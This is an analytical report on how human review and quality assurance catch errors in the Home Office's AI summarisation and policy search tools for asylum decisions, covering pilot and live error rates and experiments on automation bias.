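# Quality control of AI-assisted administrative decisions: how human review and existing quality assurance perform

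## How administrative decisions are checked and where AI tools enter

An administrative decision settles one person's case with a public authority, for example whether they are granted asylum or paid a disability benefit. This report uses "caseworker" for any official who examines a case and makes or drafts the decision, whatever their job title. Because caseworkers make mistakes, agencies check their work. Quality control means checking individual outputs or decisions so that someone can correct the faulty ones. Quality assurance (QA) is the wider system of sampling, marking and feedback that an agency uses to learn how good its decisions are.

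Most of these checks are older than the AI tools that caseworkers now use to summarise evidence, search policy or draft text. An AI-assisted decision is one that a human signs after using such a tool's output. A tool error is a fault in that output, such as a false statement, an omitted fact or a wrong recommendation, whether or not it changes the decision. A decision error is a fault in the reasoning, procedure or outcome of the finished decision. Whether a tool error leads to a decision error depends on who looks at the case after the tool has run and what information they have.

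### One claim from interview to tribunal

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, decides adults' asylum claims. Officials first take biometric data and ask for documents at a screening interview. The applicant then sets out the claim in detail at a later, substantive interview. This usually produces an audio recording and a typed transcript, both available to the applicant or the applicant's lawyer, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

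A caseworker, who need not be the person who held the interview, then decides the claim using the transcript, the applicant's documents and the Home Office's country notes, which describe the risk of persecution in particular countries. The caseworker first asks whether, on the balance of probabilities, the applicant has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that would cause fear of persecution, and does fear it. The caseworker then assesses the risk on return, for which a reasonable likelihood is enough. In *Karanakaran* (2000) the Court of Appeal held that the caseworker must take everything material into account throughout. At this stage every option is still open to the caseworker, who can call the applicant back for another interview, grant the claim or refuse it. Later checkers depend heavily on the written reasons, which the Home Office's staff instruction *Drafting,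 implementing and serving asylum decisions* (2023) requires in all cases.

A second official may read a decision before the letter goes out, when a mistake is still easy to correct because the draft can be sent back. In Britain this happens only for certain kinds of decision. The Asylum Information Database's *Number of staff and nature of the first instance authority*, part of a reference work on European asylum systems, gives the example of claims with a medico-legal report as evidence, which a specially trained colleague reviews in a check called "Second Pair of Eyes". The Home Office stopped this check in April 2023 for claims that it certifies as bound to fail. There is no public figure for how many decisions the second reader overturns.

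A small share of decisions also reaches a QA reviewer, who marks the finished decision against the agency's quality standard and gives the caseworker a score and feedback. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), reported a target of sampling 2% of decisions and 2% of interviews; the target for decisions had earlier been 3.5%. Technical specialists in the decision-making units do the marking. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check this marking, but Tuckett found units where nobody did.

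If the Home Office refuses the claim and the applicant appeals, the department may look at the case again. This pre-appeal review takes place after the appeal is lodged and before the tribunal considers it, according to ICIBI's *Call for Evidence*, which opened an inspection of the process. The reviewing unit can withdraw the refusal, but Tuckett found that it assessed only a limited number of appeals.

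The First-tier Tribunal is the first body outside the Home Office to check a decision. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Short overview of the asylum procedure*, the applicant has 14 days to appeal, and the hearing is broadly adversarial, with a presenting officer or barrister arguing the Home Office's side. The judge can overturn the refusal. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal needs permission and concerns only points of law. Only refusals that applicants contest reach the tribunals, so this process does not check mistaken grants. Tuckett also found no structured way of telling caseworkers how their decisions had fared on appeal.

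### Stopping errors and measuring them

Review of a draft before issue serves a different purpose from sampled review afterwards. In *Practical Guide on Quality Assurance in Asylum Procedures*, written for the European Union Agency for Asylum, Riemsma, Veijonen and Wild (2024) recommend that at least one other person review every draft decision before the authority issues it, which they call the four-eyes principle. For monitoring, they prefer decisions that have already been issued, because this avoids delay and tests whether the earlier safeguards were enough to produce a sound final decision. Correction is still possible at that stage, since a grave deficiency may oblige the authority to withdraw the decision and examine the claim again. But with a random sample of 2%, even a reviewer who never missed a fault would find only about one in fifty of the faulty decisions.

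The four-eyes check can also miss errors in an interview summary. Riemsma and colleagues accept that, for experienced caseworkers and simpler cases, the second reader may review the decision without the interview transcript. If the decision rests on a faulty summary, that reader has nothing to compare it with. A second reader who uses the same summary to save time has the same problem. This shared error then passes both checks because both relied on the same faulty source.

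Marking cases is only one part of the QA system that the guide describes. Supervisors mentor new caseworkers, a help desk answers questions, and teams meet to discuss recurring problems. Caseworkers share guidance, standard operating procedures, templates, selected case law and model decisions. For monitoring, the agency sets standards and gives each one an indicator, such as whether the decision correctly identifies and assesses the risk on return. A reviewer can mark each indicator as met, partially met or not met. The sample should be random, because caseworkers or team leaders may bias it if they pick the cases. Where possible, two assessors each review the whole case and then agree on their findings. The caseworker receives individual feedback, and managers receive an anonymised report. Before changing its guidance or training, the agency also considers what it has learned from complaints,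 outside audits and court rulings.

Riemsma and colleagues attach their indicators to the steps of two processes, the interview (from the invitation to the interview record) and the decision (from the basis of the claim to the notification). An AI summary falls between the two, so a reviewer could find the transcript complete and the letter well reasoned without opening the summary that connected them.

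The quality of a decision's reasoning does not always match the correctness of its outcome. A caseworker may rely on an outdated country note to refuse a claim that the current note would also have led them to refuse. Another may reason carefully from a transcript in which the interpreter omitted a crucial sentence, and refuse a refugee. The British marking scale has separate grades for seriously flawed decisions whose outcome is "probably correct" and "probably wrong". The word "probably" is appropriate because a reviewer can seldom find out what would have happened to the applicant on return.

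Overturned decisions are also an imperfect measure of quality. Riemsma and colleagues give the example of the Finnish Immigration Service, which sorts the decisions it loses on appeal by cause. Some causes are mistakes of procedure or law, but others are new evidence, a change in the applicant's circumstances or new policy, which do not necessarily mean that the caseworker made a mistake at the time. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* cautions that the overturn rate in internal reconsideration reflects the quality of the original decisions only to the extent that someone assures the quality of the reviews.

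### Five uses of AI in casework

AI tools enter this sequence at several points. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes summarising, transcription and eligibility tools in American state and local government, and British asylum casework uses other kinds. How well anyone can later check a decision depends heavily on whether the file shows the tool's influence.

Summarising tools condense the evidence before the caseworker weighs it. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to summarise interview transcripts. In the pilot, its summaries did not cite the parts of the transcript they drew on. An agency can keep the summary on file, but its effect on the decision is very hard to see. When the written reasons omit a fact, a later reader cannot tell whether the caseworker thought it unimportant or never saw it. Applicants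 could spot an omission, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tools, points out that they cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

The use of policy search is easier to trace, though the record is separate from the decision itself. The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions by finding and summarising country notes. The Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, states that the department logs all questions to the tool and can audit them. A log of questions does not show whether the caseworker also read the note that the tool summarised.

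A scoring or recommending tool gives the caseworker a risk score, a category or a proposed outcome. Open Rights Group's opinion cites Canada's immigration authorities' use of AI on applications that are likely to be straightforward. The agency can easily store this kind of output beside the final decision and then count overrides, the cases in which the caseworker departed from the recommendation. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the file looks the same whether the caseworker reached the view independently or just accepted the tool's recommendation.

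Text from AI drafting tools goes straight into the file, but nothing identifies it as AI-generated unless the software keeps earlier versions or the agency requires a label. Tuckett found evidence that staff had inappropriately used the general-purpose AI assistants Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose.

Checking tools read a draft or finished decision and flag possible faults, such as a missing reason. The flag and the caseworker's response to it can be recorded. A fault that the software misses leaves no record, and a busy reviewer may assume that an unflagged decision has no faults.

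These gaps in the record would matter less if people reliably noticed bad output. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows automated output that is wrong. For example, a summary might date an arrest to 2019 where the transcript has 2016, and the caseworker might then disbelieve the applicant because a court document has the earlier year. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the automated output didn't point to it. For example, the summary might leave out a threat that the applicant described, and the caseworker might never consider it. The omission is harder to catch because the threat won't appear in the refusal letter, while the wrong year probably will, and the applicant or a judge can then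 check it against the transcript.

Open Rights Group's opinion therefore recommends technical measures that compel caseworkers to view the source material, with an audit trail of each step. This would improve on a log of questions, but a record that someone opened a transcript doesn't show that they read it.

### The official position

On 28 April 2026 Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about how the department ensured that caseworkers did not receive summaries with missing or inaccurate information. His reply, also published as the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), set out several safeguards. Caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim, and they must read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding. Quality assurance staff regularly check interviews and decisions, and their framework includes checking whether the caseworker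 considered every document submitted in support of the claim. For the policy search tool, experts continue to run tests and caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was setting up the same approach for the summary tool, which had just become operational. A day earlier, when asked about the process for addressing errors, the Home Office had pointed to "existing quality control processes".

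Norris offered a human decision-maker and existing QA as safeguards when he was asked about faulty summaries. This report tests the claim his answer implies, that these safeguards are sufficient, though he never used that word or said that they catch every error.

There is a reasonable case that human review and existing QA can catch errors in AI summaries. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript has everything needed to spot a bad summary, and in the pilot a sample of decisions made with the tool held up about as well under QA as decisions made without it. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers have no duty to verify the output against the original. This can be true even if caseworkers must read the whole transcript, since they could do so without comparing the summary with it. Open Rights Group's opinion raises a stronger objection: if caseworkers do go through all the source material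 to confirm the summaries, it is difficult to see how the tool saves time. That argument is strong but not conclusive, because users in the pilot said that the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them in the case, which could make a full reading quicker without replacing it. A rule that caseworkers read the evidence is still not enough to support the claim. They must read closely enough to notice when the summary is wrong, and QA reviewers, who see a small sample, must notice when caseworkers have failed to do so.

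## Errors in the tool's output and the checks made on it

How closely a caseworker has to read depends on what errors the summaries can contain and how many faulty ones reach the caseworker.

### How a summary goes wrong

A large language model writes a summary by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word or part of a word, based on the transcript and its developers' instructions (the prompt). Because these predictions depend on the transcript, most of a summary is usually accurate. But no built-in step compares a finished sentence with the transcript, and a false sentence reads as fluently as a true one, so the caseworker can't identify errors by their style.

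Some errors are statements with no basis in the source, which researchers usually call hallucinations. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of hospital reports on the removal of blood clots from brain arteries, one model described an artery that was not mentioned in the report. In July a British judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays reporting by the magazine WIRED. WIRED did not say whether either of the department's own asylum tools was involved.

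Other errors are distortions, in which the summary changes a point that is in the source. Nearly half of the errors in the clot study concerned which side of the body the vessel was on, and one summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful. There are many opportunities for similar distortions in summaries of asylum transcripts. An applicant speaking through an interpreter may describe two arrests, or correct a date twenty pages after first giving it. A summary that merges the arrests or keeps the uncorrected date creates an inconsistency that wasn't in the applicant's account. The caseworker may then count it against the applicant's credibility.

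Omissions are harder to define, because reducing 50 pages to a short document means dropping most of what the applicant said. An omission is an error only if the fact mattered to the claim, and sometimes that depends on information outside the transcript. For example, a cousin's party membership may look incidental until the caseworker reads in a country note that the authorities also arrest members' relatives.

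Omissions are also the hardest errors to notice. A caseworker can check a statement in the summary by finding the matching passage in the transcript. To find omissions, they have to read the whole transcript and consider whether the summary should have included each passage. A doctor checking an AI-written note of a consultation may remember something the patient said that the note leaves out, but an asylum caseworker may never have met the applicant.

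All of these errors take more work to find when the tool's output has no source references. The designers of the Home Office's summary tool left references out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple, and some users told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that does include them. It answers a fixed list of questions about a heart failure patient's records and links key details to the original documents. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on its summaries often finished their review of the records more efficiently, without losing accuracy. The links help a reader check what the summary contains. The fixed list gives some protection against omissions, since the developers decide in advance what the summary must cover, but the summary can still leave out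 facts that none of the questions ask about.

### How a policy search goes wrong

The Asylum Policy Search tool can fail when it retrieves passages from the country notes or when it summarises them. If it retrieves an outdated note, or the section on men when the applicant is a woman, even a perfect summary will mislead. It may also drop a qualification from the right passage, so that "the police are generally willing to help" becomes "the police help". Country notes are themselves digests of reports by governments, journalists and human rights organisations, so the caseworker is reading information that has been summarised twice.

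A caseworker can also cause an error by asking a badly framed question. If they ask whether a religious minority is at risk, the tool may return the general position and leave out a paragraph on converts. The Home Office designed the tool so that caseworkers still need to open the full note, where they could find that paragraph, but they are most likely to look for it if they already suspect it exists.

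A faulty interview summary affects one claim, but if the policy search tool regularly misstates a country note, the same mistake can enter every claim for which a caseworker asks about that subject. Colleagues who compare their answers may then take the agreement as confirmation.

### Grading errors and counting them

A useful error rate has to reflect how serious the errors are, because a missing account of torture matters more than a misspelt street name. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such measure from medicine. Clinicians compared AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. They recorded a hallucination where the transcript did not support a sentence in the note, and an omission where the note left out something relevant from the transcript. They graded an error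 as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise as minor.

The clinicians found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and graded 84 of them as major. They found omissions for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and graded 286 as major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. If asylum summaries follow a similar pattern, most of their serious errors will be omissions, which are the hardest errors for caseworkers to see.

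These rates look low because they are per sentence. If a summary has 30 sentences and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the summary contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%. For major hallucinations alone, it is about 18%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower both figures, but the rate per summary could still be much higher than the rate per sentence.

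All seven researchers list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company, and they tested their own system for generating clinical documents. That commercial interest is a reason for some caution about their rates, though their grading method does not depend on it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting research of this kind, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries, and the Tortus figure is at the bottom of that range. The four models in the blood clot study had rates of 23 to 25%, but the examples there come from small models that anyone can download. The range is so wide that no published rate can replace a test of the particular tool on the particular documents. Such tests also seldom look at harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

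### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The Home Office did test its tools on asylum cases before introducing them. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, it developed them with a company called Methods Analytics. It ran the pilots between May and December 2024, each in two decision-making units that happened to be available, and compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not. The Home Office published these figures in April 2025:

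| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

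The 23-minute saving cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts by 32%. With policy search, they saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and about 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the Home Office warned that all of its methods relied on self-reporting.

Technical specialists checked every interview summary for accuracy before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot, and caseworkers handled the cases as usual, without a summary.

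Keeping the summaries it knew were faulty out of live cases allowed the Home Office to protect applicants, but it also meant that the pilot did not test whether caseworkers catch such errors, because they received only summaries that had passed an expert check. To estimate the caseworkers' catch rate, meaning the share of the tool errors reaching them that they detect, the Home Office would have had to know which summaries were faulty and see how caseworkers handled them. The 9% also counts only the errors that the specialists found, and nobody has published a figure for how many they missed.

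Sampled decisions made with and without the summaries had similar results in Calibre, the department's QA system, and none of the recorded reasons for marking a decision down related to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already approved, but the comparison group had only 95 logged cases, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect. The result cannot be assumed to hold in a service where most summaries reach the caseworker unscreened. The Home Office was also inconsistent in reporting it, writing in its key findings that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality but in its conclusion that the summary tool had no impact on it.

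Of the 26 users who answered the survey on the summary tool, 77% felt it helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would continue to use it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. That is about six people, though critics often repeat the figure as a share of caseworkers in general. The second survey drew only six replies, which the Home Office left out.

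The Home Office also asked about over-reliance in interviews, 11 of which were about the summary tool. No interviewee felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary omitted it would have no reason to know they had missed it.

The department published no error rate for policy search, only users' opinions. Users reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. In the survey, 79% of respondents were confident that it represented the country note accurately, and 5%, or about two people, were not. Caseworkers can judge whether an answer is useful without opening the note, but they need to open it to check accuracy. In April 2026, in response to a parliamentary question about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework, the Home Office repeated the 9% and 23% figures for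 summaries and gave none for the search tool. It added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods for both pilots.

The pilot report recommended that the department fix the limitations it had identified before any full rollout, monitor the tools continuously in the early stages, and evaluate them fully after deployment.

### Live use since April 2026

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the policy search tool in July 2025, and the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Specialists then switched from checking every summary to checking a sample. The results became public through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests, many of them part of a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group with two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer. The group published its findings on 12 October 2026 in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum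 Decisions*.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the most detailed figures, which come from the Home Office's answers to a request about quality assurance after deployment, including disclosure FOI2026 10371. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review, where 30 of the 56 examined failed.

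The passes and fails add up to 184, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained. The 45 fails are 22% of all 203 summaries, or 24% of the 184 with a known result. In the second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed and 26 did not. If all 56 came from the original 203, at least 11 of them had not failed the first review, so the 30 that failed the second may not all have failed the first. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news item from a British immigration law information service, reports that Open Rights Group gives failure rates of 22% for the first review and 15% for the second (30 of 203), but notes that the exact procedure for failing a summary is unclear.

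The lower rate is the better estimate if the second reviewers were more careful, and the higher rate is better if they were only more lenient. Either way, trained specialists looking specifically for faults can disagree about whether a summary failed. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 17% to 28% for the higher rate and 11% to 20% for the lower.

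Open Rights Group describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but the pilot measured something different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In live use, according to the Home Office's explanation quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. An accurate but useless summary could therefore fail in live use and might have passed in the pilot. The two sets of reviewers may also have seen different kinds of cases. The figures undermine any use of 9% as the current error rate, but they do not establish that the tool got worse after the pilot.

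The live criteria are more lenient on omissions. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that specialists score relevance but a low score cannot by itself fail a summary. A reviewer might still fail a summary that omitted the central threat because it was no use for orientation. But a summary that covers the claim well and leaves out one decisive incident could pass as consistent and useful for orientation. The 22% may therefore understate the share of summaries with a serious error, even if it includes some that failed for less serious reasons.

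### How much the specialists check

Open Rights Group states that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office reported the 203 checks but has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth estimates 70,000 by multiplying the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four. This is probably too high, because the tool became operational only at the end of April, and a case handled in a given month need not produce a new summary. But even if the true number were 7,000, a tenth of that estimate, specialists would have checked only about 3% of the summaries.

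Checking such a small share doesn't seriously limit measurement of the error rate, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many summaries it contains. But it does limit how many errors the checks can stop. When specialists check 3% of summaries or fewer, at least 97% reach caseworkers without an expert check. If about a fifth of those would fail the department's own test, caseworkers routinely see faulty summaries, perhaps several times a month.

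Open Rights Group also states that there is no quality assurance for the generated summaries. Taken literally, this conflicts with its own figures on the specialists' checks, so the claim probably refers to the department's regular QA. According to Illingworth, the only mandatory quality check is a monthly one on whether caseworkers have read all the evidence, and it does not cover the summary. The specialists' sampling is separate and measures the tool's performance without tracing how faulty summaries affected decisions.

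The inbox for reporting faulty summaries received seven reports in four months. Illingworth argues that voluntary channels always under-report, so the number reflects how people use the inbox more than how accurate the summaries are. That seems right, since specialists found 45 failures among only 203 summaries, and the true number across the whole service must be far greater than seven. But the low number of reports does not prove that caseworkers missed the other errors. A busy caseworker who notices a wrong date may simply rely on the transcript and move on, since reporting the error takes time and does not help with the current case. The number of reports is therefore of little use for estimating how well caseworkers catch errors.

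Policy search now receives even less scrutiny. According to EIN, Anna Turley, who had succeeded Alex Norris as the responsible minister, confirmed in August that the expert testing he had described in April had stopped. Open Rights Group found no equivalent of the specialists' sampling for this tool. The department has not published test results showing a low and stable error rate, which might have justified stopping. Country notes also change, so a tool that answered a question correctly in April may answer it wrongly once the department replaces the note.

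### The Home Office's response

The department has not disputed the sampling figures, which are its own. According to Bot Mutiny, a department spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department regularly monitors their performance. If caseworkers use the summary only as a guide to the transcript, an error in it may waste some of their time but do no further harm. However, the department has not published any measurement of how often caseworkers use the summary this way.

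The spokesperson also said that the Home Office had committed to publish updated evaluations of the rollout. The pilot report had recommended a full evaluation after deployment, but according to Illingworth, the department had still not publicly evaluated the rollout by 23 October. It plans no independent audit, on the grounds that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". The error rate can be expected to change during this stage, which would make repeated measurement more useful.

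Outsiders have had difficulty filling the gap. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, so nobody outside can tell whether it instructs the model to include, for example, every threat that the applicant described. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, upheld the department's refusal to release information about the pilot evaluation, on the grounds that it concerned the formulation of policy and that others had supplied it in confidence. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, the department says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

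Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation of their accuracy in live use. It also doubts that they have made the system faster. Its analysis, reported by EIN, found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, the mix of claims and policy changes all affect these figures, so they are not evidence that the summaries slowed work down, but they are a reason not to assume that the 23 minutes saved in a pilot led to quicker decisions across the country.

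An outside inspection is possible. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up its topics for 2027, but would not confirm which topics it was considering. The inspector also referred to its finding from the previous year that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied.

Any new evaluation may have to test a different model. Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while WIRED's report refers to the older GPT-4, which OpenAI told the magazine it would retire in January. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but it may also make different ones, and neither the pilot's 9% nor the 22% from live use would then apply to the summaries caseworkers receive.

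## Automation bias in controlled experiments

The Home Office has not published figures on how often caseworkers notice a faulty summary. Controlled experiments can provide similar figures because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how many people notice.

The early experiments on automation bias came from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants did worse at monitoring than those who worked from the instruments alone. They missed events that the computer failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). A caseworker with an AI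 summary can make both kinds of error.

### Why people accept wrong output

Four explanations recur in this research, and all of them can operate at once.

Checking an output takes effort, which people can avoid by accepting one that already looks finished. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, attribute automation bias partly to reluctance to make this effort and partly to a belief that automated systems are better than people. If effort matters, people should defer more when an output is harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do. A summary of a 50-page transcript, for example, is hard to verify.

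People also learn to trust a tool that is mostly right. A caseworker who has found forty summaries accurate has some reason to read the next one less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool may therefore lead caseworkers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that 20% of summaries are faulty and caseworkers catch 60% of those, so 8% of all summaries mislead them. If a better model halves the faulty share to 10% but caseworkers catch only 20% of the faulty summaries, 8% of all summaries still mislead them.

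Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who reads the summary first may read the transcript as an elaboration of it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that anchoring gets stronger when people working with AI have little time.

Finally, people may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine contributed to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss this as a "moral buffer", a term from Mary Cummings's work on automation. In an agency with several checks, the caseworker might rely on QA to find mistakes while the QA reviewer assumes the caseworker read the file. None of the experiments below varied who was responsible for the outcome, so they do not directly support this explanation.

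### Three Dutch experiments on algorithmic advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test automation bias in a public-sector decision, one made by a school board. Two experiments used members of the public, and the third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. Members of the public were reasonable participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

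Each participant acted as a board member of a hypothetical secondary school. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, the participant saw a short written assessment from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. One assessment was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the negative assessment never had the lowest score, so participants had to decide which source to follow.

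About half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. People also defer to human experts, so without the consultant group, deference to any official-looking number could be mistaken for deference to machines.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
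|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. The differences among members of the public were small enough to be chance, and civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. The phrase "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", which the paper's abstract uses to describe the civil servant study, refers to the absence of such bias in the two earlier studies. The two public samples together were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

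The timing of the survey probably contributed to the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm. They took it in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor, and had wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer statistically significant.

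The experiments show that people do not ignore contrary evidence in front of them just because a machine produced the other number. That evidence was in the same small table as the score, so the experiments do not show whether people would look for it, as a caseworker with a summary and a long transcript must. The results also cannot be read as a catch rate of 90% or more, because the score was not an error. Participants had been given an accuracy figure of 95% for the score and none for the written assessment, so the large majority who overrode the score may have relied on it too little.

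### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. It is a different problem from automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second and third experiments by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half of the participants saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent, and the other half saw a typical Dutch surname. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

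Members of the public followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher had the Moroccan name and in 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The difference was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08), and it also lost significance without the participants who had not read the task properly. The gap between the two names was smaller with the algorithm's score (about one percentage point) than with the consultants' score (about seven), but this contrast could be due to chance.

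Among civil servants the pattern reversed, and they followed the low score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that the participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with government links. In American experiments by Green and Chen, which the paper also discusses, lay participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

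The evidence is too mixed to say how common selective adherence is among officials. If it occurs, an average catch rate would hide it, because caseworkers could catch most errors but often miss those that confirm what they already suspect about applicants from a particular country.

### Food assistance caseworkers with a chatbot

Unlike the Dutch task, the questions in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) had right answers. Between May and July 2025, the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in California that help people with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance scheme. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They advise clients on many programmes and do not decide claims.

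Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical clients, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the topics on mistakes that official quality control reviews had found in SNAP cases, and two quality control experts confirmed the correct answer to each question. The questions were therefore harder than those caseworkers normally face, and caseworkers said only about half resembled situations they met with clients.

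A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models had written the suggestions, but the researchers chose in advance which questions would come with a wrong one, so that the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. They asked everyone not to use other tools, such as Google.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25% expected from guessing. Chatbots that were 53 to 73% accurate raised this by an average of 8 percentage points, those 80 to 93% accurate by 24 points, and those at least 96% accurate by 27 points.

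Caseworkers were less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues compared answers on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which at least 75% of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions were easy.

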